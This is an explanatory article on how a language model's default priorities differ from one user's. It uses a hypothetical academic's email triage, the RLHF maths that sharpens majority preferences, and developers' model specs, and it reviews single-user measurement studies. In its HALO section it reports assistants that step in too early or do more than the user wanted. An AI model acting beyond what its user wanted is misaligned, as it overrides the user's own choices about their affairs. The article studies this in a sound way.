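# Correcting a language model's default priorities to match one user's: preference files, playbooks and memory

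## What default priorities are and why they miss the individual

A general-purpose language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, makes small judgements about what matters whenever it helps someone run their affairs. It decides, for example, which message to put at the top of a list or which task to leave until next week. If nobody has told it what the person cares about, it still ranks things, and in much the same way for everybody. People who want a different ranking mostly get one by writing a file of standing preferences, instructions for a recurring task, or notes that the product saves in one session and supplies in the next.

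Dana, a hypothetical user, runs a research group, writes in the mornings and reads email at 16:00. Before then, only her two doctoral students and her child's school may interrupt her. On a Tuesday at 8:45 she opens her assistant, which has access to her mail and calendar, and types "Good morning, what does today look like?" The reply opens with her fourteen unread messages, including one from a journal chasing a late review and one from the dean's office asking for figures by noon. Dana had a paragraph half formed in her head, but now she is thinking about the dean's figures. The summary is accurate and reads well, but the assistant has wrongly ranked her email above her writing.

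The model acted on its *default priorities*, the ranking of what matters that it uses when nobody has told it anything about the user. Dana's *personal priorities* are the ranking she would endorse for her own affairs, including its exceptions (the students, the school). The *priority gap* is the difference between the two rankings, measured by how many decisions the user would have made differently.

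The words "would endorse" matter because Dana doesn't always act on the priorities she endorses. She sometimes gives in and checks her mail at half past nine, so a log of her clicks would suggest that she likes email in the morning, and she would disagree. Differences are counted in decisions because a model has no written list of priorities to compare with Dana's. Its "ranking" is shorthand for what it does. When both rankings lead to the same choice, as on a morning when the only new message is from the school, there is no difference to count.

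### Telling the gap from other faults

An assistant can fail Dana for reasons unrelated to its priorities. It may lack a fact, as when it doesn't show her a message from the school because the school has changed its address. Giving it the new address fixes the decision. It may lack skill, as when Dana tells it to hold everything except messages from her students and the school, and it lets a conference invitation through because it confused two surnames. Or it may get every decision right but use a style she doesn't want, such as greeting her with three exclamation marks.

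The priority gap is hard to separate from missing facts, since "Dana writes in the mornings" is itself a fact. One way to separate them is to imagine that the assistant has a complete brief on who every sender is, what each one wants, when it is due and what is on the calendar, but nothing about what Dana cares about. The wrong decisions it would still make are the priority gap. If it were then given her priorities in full, any remaining wrong decisions would be failures of skill, or failures of the text to steer the model.

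It helps to distinguish these before fixing anything, because a better model cures only some of them. A more capable model with no information about Dana may just write a better summary of an inbox she didn't want to see. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public document about how its models should behave, argues more generally that intelligence can often replace rules in fields like mathematics, where success has an objective test, but does not settle which trade-offs to make where people's values differ.

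Much of the argument for personalisation is about style. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) starts from people who differ over whether they want a short definition or a long explanation with examples, or whether they like formal notation or analogies. The mechanisms carry over to priorities, but gains measured on style may not, since an assistant can adopt Dana's favourite tone perfectly and still open with the dean.

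### What the model can read

A model works from the text it can read at one time, called its *context window*. The window holds instructions, notes about the user, the conversation so far and the task. Its size is limited and measured in tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI (2025) described the input as a list of messages, each with a role that marks whether it came from the company, an application developer, the user or a tool. In the same document, OpenAI warned that when a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the limit, the product drops part of it and gives priority to keeping the newest and most relevant text. The user may not know which parts the model still sees.

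The *system prompt* is text that the business running a product puts into the context window ahead of anything the user types. It can give the model a persona, restrict its topics or set the order of its work, and users often can't see it.

Anything Dana writes, whether a preference file, a set of task instructions or a saved note, affects the model only as text in its context window. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that produce its default behaviour. Gârbacea classes this as context-based personalisation, which needs no change to the weights. OpenAI likewise classes memory and custom instructions as features of the product around the model.

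A written correction can work only while its text is in the context window, and the default returns when the text drops out. Even while the text is there, the correction may not work. Gârbacea notes that prompts change a model's surface behaviour more readily than its underlying patterns of reasoning, and some trained values are hard to steer with text.

### Where the defaults come from

A model's defaults come from at least four sources: its training text, the human judgements that shaped it afterwards, the behaviour its developer intended, and the system prompt of the product it runs in.

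Training begins with predicting the next token in an enormous body of writing, and the model picks up what that writing presents as normal. For example, Gârbacea notes that models asked what a wedding looks like describe Western conventions. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite earlier findings that models favour frequent items over rare ones, and that on questions of opinion they often put more than 99% of the probability on the dominant view. Email may get its high rank in the same way, which is a reasonable guess but only a guess, because people in office correspondence and productivity advice often apologise for late replies and rarely say that they'll wait until a set time to look at their email.

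The system prompt is the easiest source to overlook because its effects look just like the model's own habits. In January 2026, OpenAI changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the change as a system prompt update. The notes also say that OpenAI shortened another model's default thinking time after observing that users preferred faster responses. If Dana's assistant is a mail product, its system prompt may well tell the model to start with unread messages. In that case the fault is in the product, and the same model might never start with unread messages in another application.

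### Pooled judgements, worked through

After learning from text, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human raters read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score responses. The language model then trains to produce responses that score well.

The usual reward model rests on a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If responses $A$ and $B$ have scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ is

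$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The vote depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give an even split, and a larger difference gives a more lopsided one. Suppose 70% of raters (an invented figure) prefer reply $A$, which opens with email, to reply $B$, which opens with the day's main piece of work. A score difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ reproduces this vote.

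So far the reward model has recorded the split faithfully. The distortion comes in the next step. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting behaviour. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way of saying how far one probability distribution lies from another, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. (A "policy" is just the model regarded as a rule for choosing responses.) For the two replies this gives

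$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With even starting odds and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favour of email first become $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1. If Dana asked the same question every morning, she could expect the reply she wants about once in thirteen years.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the two-response result in general form and report that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. The value used for Dana is therefore at the gentle end. Their own example has 80% of people on one side, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the trained model sides with them 99.9999% of the time. The odds depend on both numbers:

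| Raters preferring email first | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.1 | Odds at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | about 4,800 to 1 | about 6 × 10³⁶ to 1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | about 1 million to 1 | about 2 × 10⁶⁰ to 1 |

At $\beta = 1$ the model's behaviour would match the vote. At the values developers use, a modest majority turns into near-certainty.

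These figures assume that there are only two possible replies, that the model starts out equally likely to give either, that the reward model fits the votes exactly, and that training runs to the optimum. Real training often stops before that point. Xiao and colleagues note that early stopping appears to be one of OpenAI's methods, and that it reduces the effect without removing it, because the target itself is skewed. The starting odds also matter. A model that began at 10 to 1 in favour of Dana's kind of morning would still end at about 480 to 1 against it, and one that had absorbed the email habit from its training text would end at more than 4,800 to 1 against it.

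Xiao and colleagues found that standard RLHF left the behaviour of two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, some distance from the preferences recorded in their reward models. Changing the penalty cut that distance by 41% for OPT-1.3B and 29% for Llama-2-7B. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the experiments support the direction of the effect but provide little evidence of its size in current models.

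Sharpening may also reduce noise by amplifying the majority view. Slocum and colleagues mention that raters disagree 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and that much of this may be random error. But *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research showing that disagreement can also reflect ambiguity, subjective interpretation or real differences in values. Anonymous votes alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart. When people disagree about how to order a morning, differences in how they live seem a likelier explanation than error.

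Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove the general result that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks options by *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats the alternatives once the hidden context has been averaged out. In their example, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students miss information about how to afford college.

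That example depends on how strongly raters feel, which a vote between two responses doesn't capture. Suppose putting email first is worth one unit of benefit to each of 70 raters, while a protected morning is worth ten units to each of the other 30. The protected morning has the greater total benefit, 300 units to 70, but email still wins the vote 70 to 30. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) tries to infer strength of preference from how long raters take to decide, but the standard method uses only their choices.

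A fairer way of pooling would not help Dana much. A model that always opens with email suits 70% of users. A model that reproduced the vote, opening with email seven mornings in ten for everyone, would suit the average user only 58% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$). It would suit Dana three mornings in ten, with no way to predict which. Proportional answers make sense when many readers want to see the range of opinion on a political question, but for one person's diary, a developer who knows nothing about the person does best by going with the majority.

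Defaults that follow the majority on each question can suit an "average user" who, as Gârbacea writes, may match nobody in particular. If five independent choices each split raters 70 to 30, only 17% of people side with the majority on all five. Everyone else has a priority gap on at least one choice, even though each default was the best available guess.

Gârbacea concludes that developers should train models to learn individual preferences, with text in the context window as a complement. For anyone who can't retrain a model, adding that text is the easier option. The calculation concerns a single prompt that told the raters nothing about the user. Had it included the sentence "I don't read email before 16:00", most raters would presumably have marked down the reply that opened with the inbox, whatever their own habits. Dana's context is no longer hidden once it is in the window. This inference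 is the main theoretical reason to expect written priorities to work at all, and it suggests they will work best when they are clear enough that strangers would agree on how to apply them.

### What the developers say they want

Defaults come partly from text and votes, and partly from developers' decisions about what behaviour to train for. Their published descriptions of that behaviour leave a good deal of room for someone like Dana.

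Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. On helpfulness it asks the model to attend to several things at once:

- Immediate desires are what the person wants from this exchange. Dana asked what her day looks like.
- Final goals are the motives behind the request. She wants to finish a draft.
- Background desiderata are standards a reply should meet although the person hasn't stated them, and might not mention them even when asked about their goals. Anthropic's example is staying in the programming language the user is already using. Dana's rule about mornings belongs here, which is why it so easily goes missing.
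- Autonomy covers the user's right to make decisions about their own life. If Dana lets the dean wait until 16:00, the assistant may say that this looks risky, and should then respect her choice.
- Wellbeing means the user's long-term flourishing, pursued without paternalism.

The constitution directs the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. An assistant that has read Dana's rule can still make either error. It could read the rule too literally and let the school's fundraising newsletter interrupt her at ten because the school is on the list, or read it too liberally, decide that she really wants less email, and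 start unsubscribing her. Anthropic asks the model to look for the most plausible interpretation, avoid piling up assumptions about what a user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

It also describes defaults as layered. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, the businesses that deploy Claude ("operators") adjust the defaults within those bounds, usually through the system prompt, and users adjust them further within what the operator allows. Operators can restrict what users may adjust, so even an excellent preference file might not let Dana change the default she minds.

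OpenAI's Model Spec is more legalistic. The version of 27 October 2025 gives every instruction a level of authority, with higher levels overriding lower ones. Root rules come from the document itself, and nobody can override them. System rules come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products. Developer instructions come from whoever builds an application, user instructions come from the person typing, and guidelines rank below both.

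For priorities, the important difference between defaults is what can override them. Only an explicit instruction overrides a user-level default. OpenAI's commentary gives truthfulness and objectivity as examples, on the ground that they shouldn't change unless someone asks. Implicit evidence, such as context or the user's history, can also override a guideline. In the document's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. The commentary describes defaults in general as the model's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference, and defends them as predictable. It also acknowledges that the model rarely knows the user's full situation.

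If anyone had written down the habit of opening with email, it would be a guideline-level default. In principle, then, Dana should be able to override it with a one-line instruction, or perhaps with a few weeks of visible behaviour.

A text's authority depends partly on how it reaches the model, though. Under the October 2025 wording, tool outputs and quoted material have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. A preference file that the model fetches with a tool therefore has less authority than the same words in Dana's own message. According to OpenAI's release notes for that version, however, a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool output as implicitly authoritative when that fits the user's intent.

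OpenAI has revised the document several times since, most recently on 29 October 2026. The new version is organised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, this means understanding what users, developers and the company intend and value, because following instructions literally isn't enough. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts and found that the chain of command is fundamentally unchanged, that user-level principles can still be explicitly overridden, and that guidelines are still weak defaults that context can displace.

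Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a new section in OpenAI's document on using context, memory and personalisation in proportion. In one example, a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that the form of an answer should follow each user's preferences. Infobae also reports OpenAI's caution that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Anthropic attaches a similar warning to its constitution, so neither text is evidence of what an assistant will do, and the only way to find out is to count its decisions on a real inbox.

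Under the other addition, which covers people who change their minds, the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but whether to send it is up to them. Thezvi reports a related case, in which a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a cake. A later instruction normally replaces an earlier one at the same level, but here the model should check before ordering unless the user says they know about the earlier rule and want the cake anyway.

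By that reasoning, if Dana types "show me my inbox" at 10 a.m., the assistant should ask whether she means to set her rule aside and comply if she says yes. Thezvi would prefer to let people make rules for themselves that are harder to set aside. Dana might agree with him at 8:45 and disagree at ten, and her personal priorities are whichever of those two views she would stand by.

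## Measuring the gap for one person

Dana can measure her priority gap before she writes any instructions. She needs a couple of hundred real decisions, her own verdict on each, and a simple baseline to compare the assistant's score with. Her memory is a poor substitute, because she remembers the morning the assistant put the dean first and forgets the forty messages it handled as she would have. She will also need the measurement for comparison after a correction.

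The most useful worked example is Lucca (2026), in *Measure Before You Train*, a preprint from October 2026, revised in November. It concerns a personal email agent called Foyer, which decides what type each message is, how urgent it is, and whether to draft a reply, create a task or ignore it. Lucca checked such decisions against the inbox owner's own. With small changes, the procedure fits Dana:

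1. Choose one decision with a short list of answers. "Is my assistant good at email?" gives her nothing to count, but "should this message interrupt me before 16:00?" does. Lucca asked for the type, one of three levels of urgency, and three yes-or-no answers: whether the email needs a reply, whether it needs action within 48 hours, and whether it is noise.
2. Sample real cases from several ordinary weeks. If only a handful come from her students or the school, Dana can add older ones, but she should score those separately because the mixture no longer resembles her inbox.
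3. Freeze what the model saw. She saves each message as it stood, with the date and anything else that was in the context window, and strips out passwords and security codes. Otherwise next month's test will run on different inputs, and a later reply in the thread may give the answer away.
4. Label the cases before looking at the assistant's answers. She records the decision she would endorse.
5. Run the assistant *zero-shot*, which means with a description of the task but no examples from her. It should have no preference file or saved notes either.
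6. Keep threads together when dividing the cases. Some labels may later serve as examples for the model, and the rest stay aside as *held-out cases* for testing. Two messages in one thread share a subject, a sender and often quoted text, so a system that has one of them as an example can get the other right just by recognising the thread.
7. Work out the score of always giving the commonest answer.

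People tend to skip the last step, but the other numbers are hard to interpret without it. Suppose that Dana should have been interrupted for 8 of her 200 sampled messages. An assistant that holds everything until 16:00 scores 96%, although it never lets a message from the school through. Another that interrupts her thirty times, including all eight times it should, scores 89%. Dana might well prefer the second. She needs the score an assistant would get by always giving the most common answer, usually called the *base rate*, and a separate count of each kind of mistake.

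She also needs to know how far chance could have moved the result. Lucca's main sample had 231 emails, which gives an accuracy score a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. With 60 emails, the margin would be nearly twelve. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so one person can sensibly stop at a couple of hundred, provided she doesn't read much into a difference of three points.

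### Why the assistant's own labels won't do

An assistant that sorts mail usually stores the labels it assigns, but these can't be used to measure its accuracy. Foyer had stored a type for every message using simple keyword rules: "price" or "quote" in the subject line or preview made the message an offer, and "help" made it a request. The rules would have scored 100% if Lucca had tested them against these stored types, but they matched the owner's labels only 28% of the time. Calling every message an "update" would have been right 57% of the time.

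A better model doesn't remove the circularity. *Argo* (Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) aims to mark important business email far more cheaply than a large model can, and uses GPT-4.1's labels as the reference. That choice makes sense if the aim is to get the same labels for less money, but a high score means agreement with GPT-4.1's default priorities, since nobody asked the recipients what mattered to them.

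A less obvious version of the problem arises when the user confirms or corrects labels that a model has proposed. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers tagged quotations from community discussions with themes. Some worked unaided, and others saw GPT-4's suggested tags. The researchers then graded GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both false alarms and misses. The same GPT-4 answers averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels made with its suggestions in view. The suggestions made workers more confident but didn't save them time.

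Expertise seems to offer limited protection against being swayed by a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they could see its suggestions. Dana may be harder to sway because she knows her own affairs better than an annotator knows a stranger's transcript, but hiding the column is still an easy precaution.

Lucca only partly avoided this problem. While labelling, the owner didn't see Foyer's stored verdicts but did see model annotators' proposals for type and urgency, and kept 110 of the first 115 type proposals. The proposals may have been good, or the owner may have accepted them without much scrutiny.

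### Eleven systems on one inbox

The 231 emails were in Italian and English. Lucca compared eleven systems of four kinds on them. One was Foyer's stored output. Another was a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, which learned from the owner's labels which words, word pairs and senders went with each answer. Three were generative language models. The other six were *decision models*, which pick from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Two of these ran on a provider's servers ("hosted") and four on an ordinary graphics card ("local").

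Every zero-shot system received the same definitions of urgency. High meant action within about 48 hours or an appointment that day, medium meant action or careful reading with no near deadline, and low meant no action. The owner had labeled 70% of the emails low.

| System | Urgency accuracy | Type accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the owner's labels | 0.736 | 0.788 |
| Nimble v4-max (hosted decision model) | 0.714 | 0.701 |
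| *Always the commonest answer* | *0.697* | *0.571* |
| Foyer's stored output | 0.684 | 0.277 |
| Gemma 4 31B (generative) | 0.645 | 0.732 |
| Gemma 4 26B (generative) | 0.628 | 0.740 |
| Jev (hosted decision model) | 0.550 | 0.727 |
| Tev1 4B (local decision model) | 0.450 | 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (generative) | 0.437 | 0.571 |
| Nimble 9B (local decision model) | 0.411 | 0.619 |
| Jeva-4B (local decision model) | 0.264 | 0.498 |
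| Tev1 0.8B (local decision model) | 0.251 | 0.623 |

On urgency, Nimble v4-max was the only zero-shot system to beat the base rate, by four emails. The trained classifier beat the base rate by nine. Both margins could easily be due to chance. The local decision models did badly because they marked most of the mail medium or high. The most extreme, Tev1 0.8B, marked 151 emails medium, 66 high and 14 low, while the owner marked 161 low.

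In the table, Gemma 4 26B scored 17 points above the base rate on type but 7 points below it on urgency, using the same emails. It could tell a request from a newsletter, but its urgency labels didn't reflect what the owner thought needed action.

That could be a priority gap, or the model could have misread the messages. Lucca's best evidence comes from two people who independently labelled 60 of the emails, seeing only the sender, subject, date and body. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after discounting matches expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Against the owner's labels, the two annotators scored 0.81 and 0.86 on email type, but only 0.15 and 0.05 on whether an email needs a reply.

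The counts behind those last figures help. The owner thought 18 of the 60 emails needed a reply, while each annotator thought five did. Since everyone mostly answered "no", chance alone would produce agreement on two-thirds of the emails. Working back from the published kappa, the first annotator agreed with the owner on 43 of the 60, or 72%, which sounds respectable until chance comes out:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.717 - 0.667}{1 - 0.667} = 0.15$$

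Only three of that annotator's five emails were among the owner's 18. For the second annotator it was two.

Lucca's interpretation is that "needs a reply" depends mainly on the owner's threshold for what deserves an answer, which can't be determined from the text of an email. This fits the rest of the results, so the owner's labels are not necessarily unreliable.

When Lucca graded the systems against either annotator instead of the owner, the trained classifier no longer ranked first on urgency or on any of the three yes-or-no questions, because part of its advantage came from having learned this owner's conventions. But the evidence is weak, since the margins of error around both kappas include zero and the annotators agreed with each other only somewhat better (0.35, also with a wide margin).

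The direction of the disagreement matters when writing a correction. Both annotators would have answered far fewer emails than the owner, but one of them rated more emails as urgent, marking 28 of the 60 medium or high where the owner marked 17. An instruction such as "treat my email as less important" might therefore improve the urgency labels for this owner but worsen the choice of which emails to answer.

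Dana could use the method by asking two colleagues to label 60 of her messages. If they agree with her on a message that the assistant labeled differently, the assistant probably lacks skill. If they also disagree with her, the decision probably depends on something that isn't in the message, either a fact about her life or one of her priorities.

### What the owner's words added

If the model lacks information about the owner, a few words from the owner should help. Lucca tested this on a different decision, which of 18 projects, if any, an email belonged to. The test used 352 emails from a second, deliberately difficult sample. When Nimble v4-max was given only the project names, its accuracy was 0.281, lower than the 0.330 it would have scored by always choosing the most common project. The owner then wrote one line describing each project and its emails, without naming people or companies,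 and Lucca cut each line to 120 characters. With these descriptions, accuracy rose to 0.682, compared with 0.761 for the trained classifier on the same emails.

Eighteen short lines reduced the deficit from 48 points to eight. The other hosted models also improved, Jev from 0.270 to 0.619 and Gemma 4 26B from 0.287 to 0.545. Results varied more among the small local models. Nimble 9B doubled its score, Tev1 4B gained four points, and Jeva-4B fell from 0.210 to 0.114. Whether a written explanation helps evidently depends on the model.

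The result is encouraging because it shows that models can make good use of a sentence the owner writes. But a project description is closer to a fact than to a priority. Applying a priority such as "my writing comes before my email" requires a different kind of judgement, and Lucca didn't test anything like it.

Examples helped less. Lucca put three labelled emails per class into the prompt and asked again for the message type. Gemma 4 26B went from 0.74 to 0.73 and Qwen2.5-7B gained one point, at six to eight times the cost per email. But message type was the only label on which strangers already agreed with the owner, so the models had little to learn from the examples. Examples might help more with "needs a reply", where the models had much more to learn.

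Some information belongs in a record instead of a prompt. When Lucca asked Gemma 4 26B to infer the sender's relationship to the owner from a single message, it was right 60% of the time, against a base rate of 50%. Copying the relationship from another labelled email from the same address gave the right answer 98.6% of the time, but was possible for only 63% of the emails. Adding the copied relationship and a rule for automated monitoring alerts raised the share of needed tasks that Gemma created from 25% to 65%. For Dana, a list of her students' addresses would serve the same purpose.

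### The price of a missed email

Accuracy treats every mistake alike, and Dana doesn't. Lucca therefore combined the labels into actions and gave each kind of mistake a price:

$$L(c) = c\,m + t + 0.5\,d + n$$

Here $m$ is the number of emails the system ignored even though they needed a reply or a task, $t$ the number of useless tasks it created, $d$ the number of useless drafts, and $n$ the number of noise emails it left in the inbox. A useless task has a weight of 1, so $c$ is the number of useless tasks the owner would put up with to avoid one missed email. Leftover noise also needs a positive weight, because otherwise a system could avoid every miss without penalty by never ignoring anything.

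In the sample, 68 emails needed a reply or a task. The trained classifier ignored 12 of them, while Gemma 4 26B ignored three but created a good deal of clutter. At $c = 10$ the classifier costs $120 + 2 + 3.5 + 4 = 129.5$ and Gemma costs $30 + 19 + 10.5 + 40 = 99.5$. At $c = 5$ the order reverses:

| System | Missed | Useless tasks | Useless drafts | Noise left | Cost at c = 5 | Cost at c = 10 |
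|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 12 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 69.5 | 129.5 |
| Classifier, cautious cut-off | 7 | 3 | 7 | 33 | 74.5 | 109.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3 | 19 | 21 | 40 | 84.5 | 99.5 |

The classifier's weighted error is $12c + 9.5$ and Gemma's is $3c + 69.5$, so they are equal at about $c = 6.7$. Someone who would accept five pointless tasks to avoid a missed email ($c = 5$) would do better with the classifier. Someone who would accept ten ($c = 10$) would do better with Gemma, even though the classifier is more accurate on every label.

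The second row of the table shows the same classifier with a different setting. The classifier gives each email a probability of being noise, and Lucca chose the cut-off for ignoring an email to minimise the cost at $c = 10$. Missed emails fell from 12 to seven, but more noise reached the inbox. The rule for combining labels also affects the cost. In the first version, an email marked as noise was ignored even if the system had also marked it as needing a reply. Without any change to the model, letting the reply or task label override the noise label reduced the cautious classifier's cost at $c = 10$ to 81.5, the lowest of any combination Lucca tried on this sample.

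Gemma returned no probabilities, so there was no cut-off to move. With a model like that, the user can try saying in words how much worse one error is than the other. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) compares a prompt with no stated priorities against seven that do this in ordinary language, for decisions in emergency medicine. Dana could write that she would rather see ten unimportant messages than miss one from the school. But the ratio depends on the sender. It might be a hundred for the school and less than one for a conference invitation, and a single $c$ hides that difference.

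These results don't establish which system is best for the owner. At $c = 10$, the cautious classifier's cost was 10 higher than Gemma's, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from 57 lower to 81 higher, and no cost difference among the leading systems was significant on this sample. On the difficult sample of 722 emails, the cautious classifier had the lowest cost for any $c$ above 4. However, Lucca had picked part of that sample because language models were likely to make errors on it, and had shown the owner the classifier's proposals first, so the comparison is biased towards the classifier.

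### Do the strongest models over-rate email?

Lucca's study is not enough to answer this. It is an independent preprint that covers one owner, and its data must stay private. The owner chose the type and urgency labels after seeing model proposals. The study also tested no frontier model. The local models that marked nearly everything urgent are small, so their failure is weak evidence about an assistant built on the best model available in late 2026.

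A second single-user test used a stronger model. In *triage embedding classifier*, an undated post about a personal project, a developer sorted his own mail into "priority", "FYI" and "ignore". GPT-5.2, given written criteria, agreed with him on 68% of the test emails. A classifier trained on about 300 of his labels agreed with him on 82% of its 90 test emails. Always answering "ignore" would have scored 47% on those 90. GPT-5.2 did well on the categories his prompt described and poorly on borderline cases. The post doesn't break down GPT-5.2's mistakes, so it is unclear whether the model tended to overrate or underrate the importance of his mail.

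Benchmarks for email agents mostly don't measure how well an agent's priorities match its user's. *EmailBench* (2026), for example, grades whether an agent completes a workflow. In one recorded failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to triage an inbox and stopped while still collecting the messages. That failure shows a lack of skill, but an agent could pass every such task and still rank the mail in an order its owner would hate.

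The closest evidence on current models comes from *HALO*, by Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026). They built simulated lives for 50 people, with email, calendar, chat and other apps, and paused them at various moments. The model could look through the records and then do nothing, alert the user, prepare something or act. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They rejected 3,575, and in 61.2% of those the model had stepped in too early or done too much. Across all responses, stepping in too early was almost three times as common as stepping in too late.

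The two best models had the lowest rates of both faults but, like the others, still intervened too early more often than too late. Claude Opus 5.5 was too early in 10.9% of its responses and too late in 3.9%, and in another 6.8% it did nothing when it should have helped. These rates come from invented scenarios, each built around some need, so they don't predict how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The annotators were also judging other people's lives, and Pei and colleagues point out that a borderline response can be useful to one user and intrusive to another. Dana, who wants almost nothing before 16:00, would presumably have rejected more of the early interventions than the annotators did.

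Studies of medical triage have larger samples, but their results may not generalise. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots made 786 errors, and in 763 of them they rated the case too urgent. They ranked the cases in a similar order and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between urgency levels. Missing a psychiatric emergency is very dangerous, so leaning towards urgency may be right in that setting but wrong for a journal's reminder about a late review.

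The direction of a model's error can also reverse with the form of the question. *AcuityBench* (2026) tested twelve models on medical cases, both in a question-and-answer format and as a conversation. In conversation, every model overstated urgency less often and understated it more often. Claude Opus 4.7 rated 7.7% of cases too urgent and 7.1% not urgent enough in the question-and-answer format, compared with 2.4% and 25.0% in conversation. If email is similar, asking the assistant to grade messages one at a time could mislead Dana about how it prioritizes her mornings. A better test would be to save a copy of the whole inbox as it stood at 8:45, type "Good morning, what does today look like?", and count the items the reply puts ahead of her writing.

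## Finding out what the person's priorities are

Dana can measure her priority gap by counting the wrong decisions, but she still has to convey her priorities to the assistant. She could write them down, show the assistant decisions she has already made, let it interview her, or correct its work and have it turn the corrections into rules. Her *stated preference* is what she says she wants, and it can differ from her *revealed preference*, which is what her choices suggest she wants.

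Writing down priorities takes a few minutes and needs no records, but people leave things out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical traveller in Melbourne who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight to Washington. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

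### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang compared two ways of showing an AI one's preferences, describing them in writing and providing past choices, in an online experiment with 267 American adults. Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then had at least a minute to write a prompt explaining how they choose, and could look back at their 13 choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that these would be used to score an AI. One agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices from the old ones, and another from the prompt. Subjects had a reason to write carefully, because an agent's choice could determine their bonus.

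| What Claude knew about the subject | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The subject's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Claude's predictions were three percentage points more accurate when it had the subject's choices than when it had the subject's prompt. The difference is statistically reliable but small, about one more correct prediction in every 33 decisions. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% of decisions correctly, so Claude used the choices reasonably well.

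Which choices Claude saw mattered more than how many it saw. Two choices were enough to match the written prompt if they came from the hard pairs, where the lotteries were close in value, or from pairs designed to expose Allais-type patterns. In one such pattern, someone prefers a sure sum to a gamble but switches to the gamble when the chance of winning each falls by the same factor. Under the standard theory, that change shouldn't affect the choice. Two choices from the easy pairs, where most people would decide alike, brought Claude only to 68%.

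The third row of the table shows that text can convey nearly all the information in the choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters and the subjects' averaged 239, so the subjects probably left out a lot. But a prompt written by a model won't necessarily capture that much. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, it scored 71% with its own prompts and 74% with Claude's.

Results varied widely from person to person. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects and the written prompt for 28%, with the rest tied. For each additional Allais-type pattern in a subject's early choices, accuracy was 4.1 points lower with the prompt and 2.6 points lower with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more complicated preferences find them harder to put into words, but that their choices still reflect those complications.

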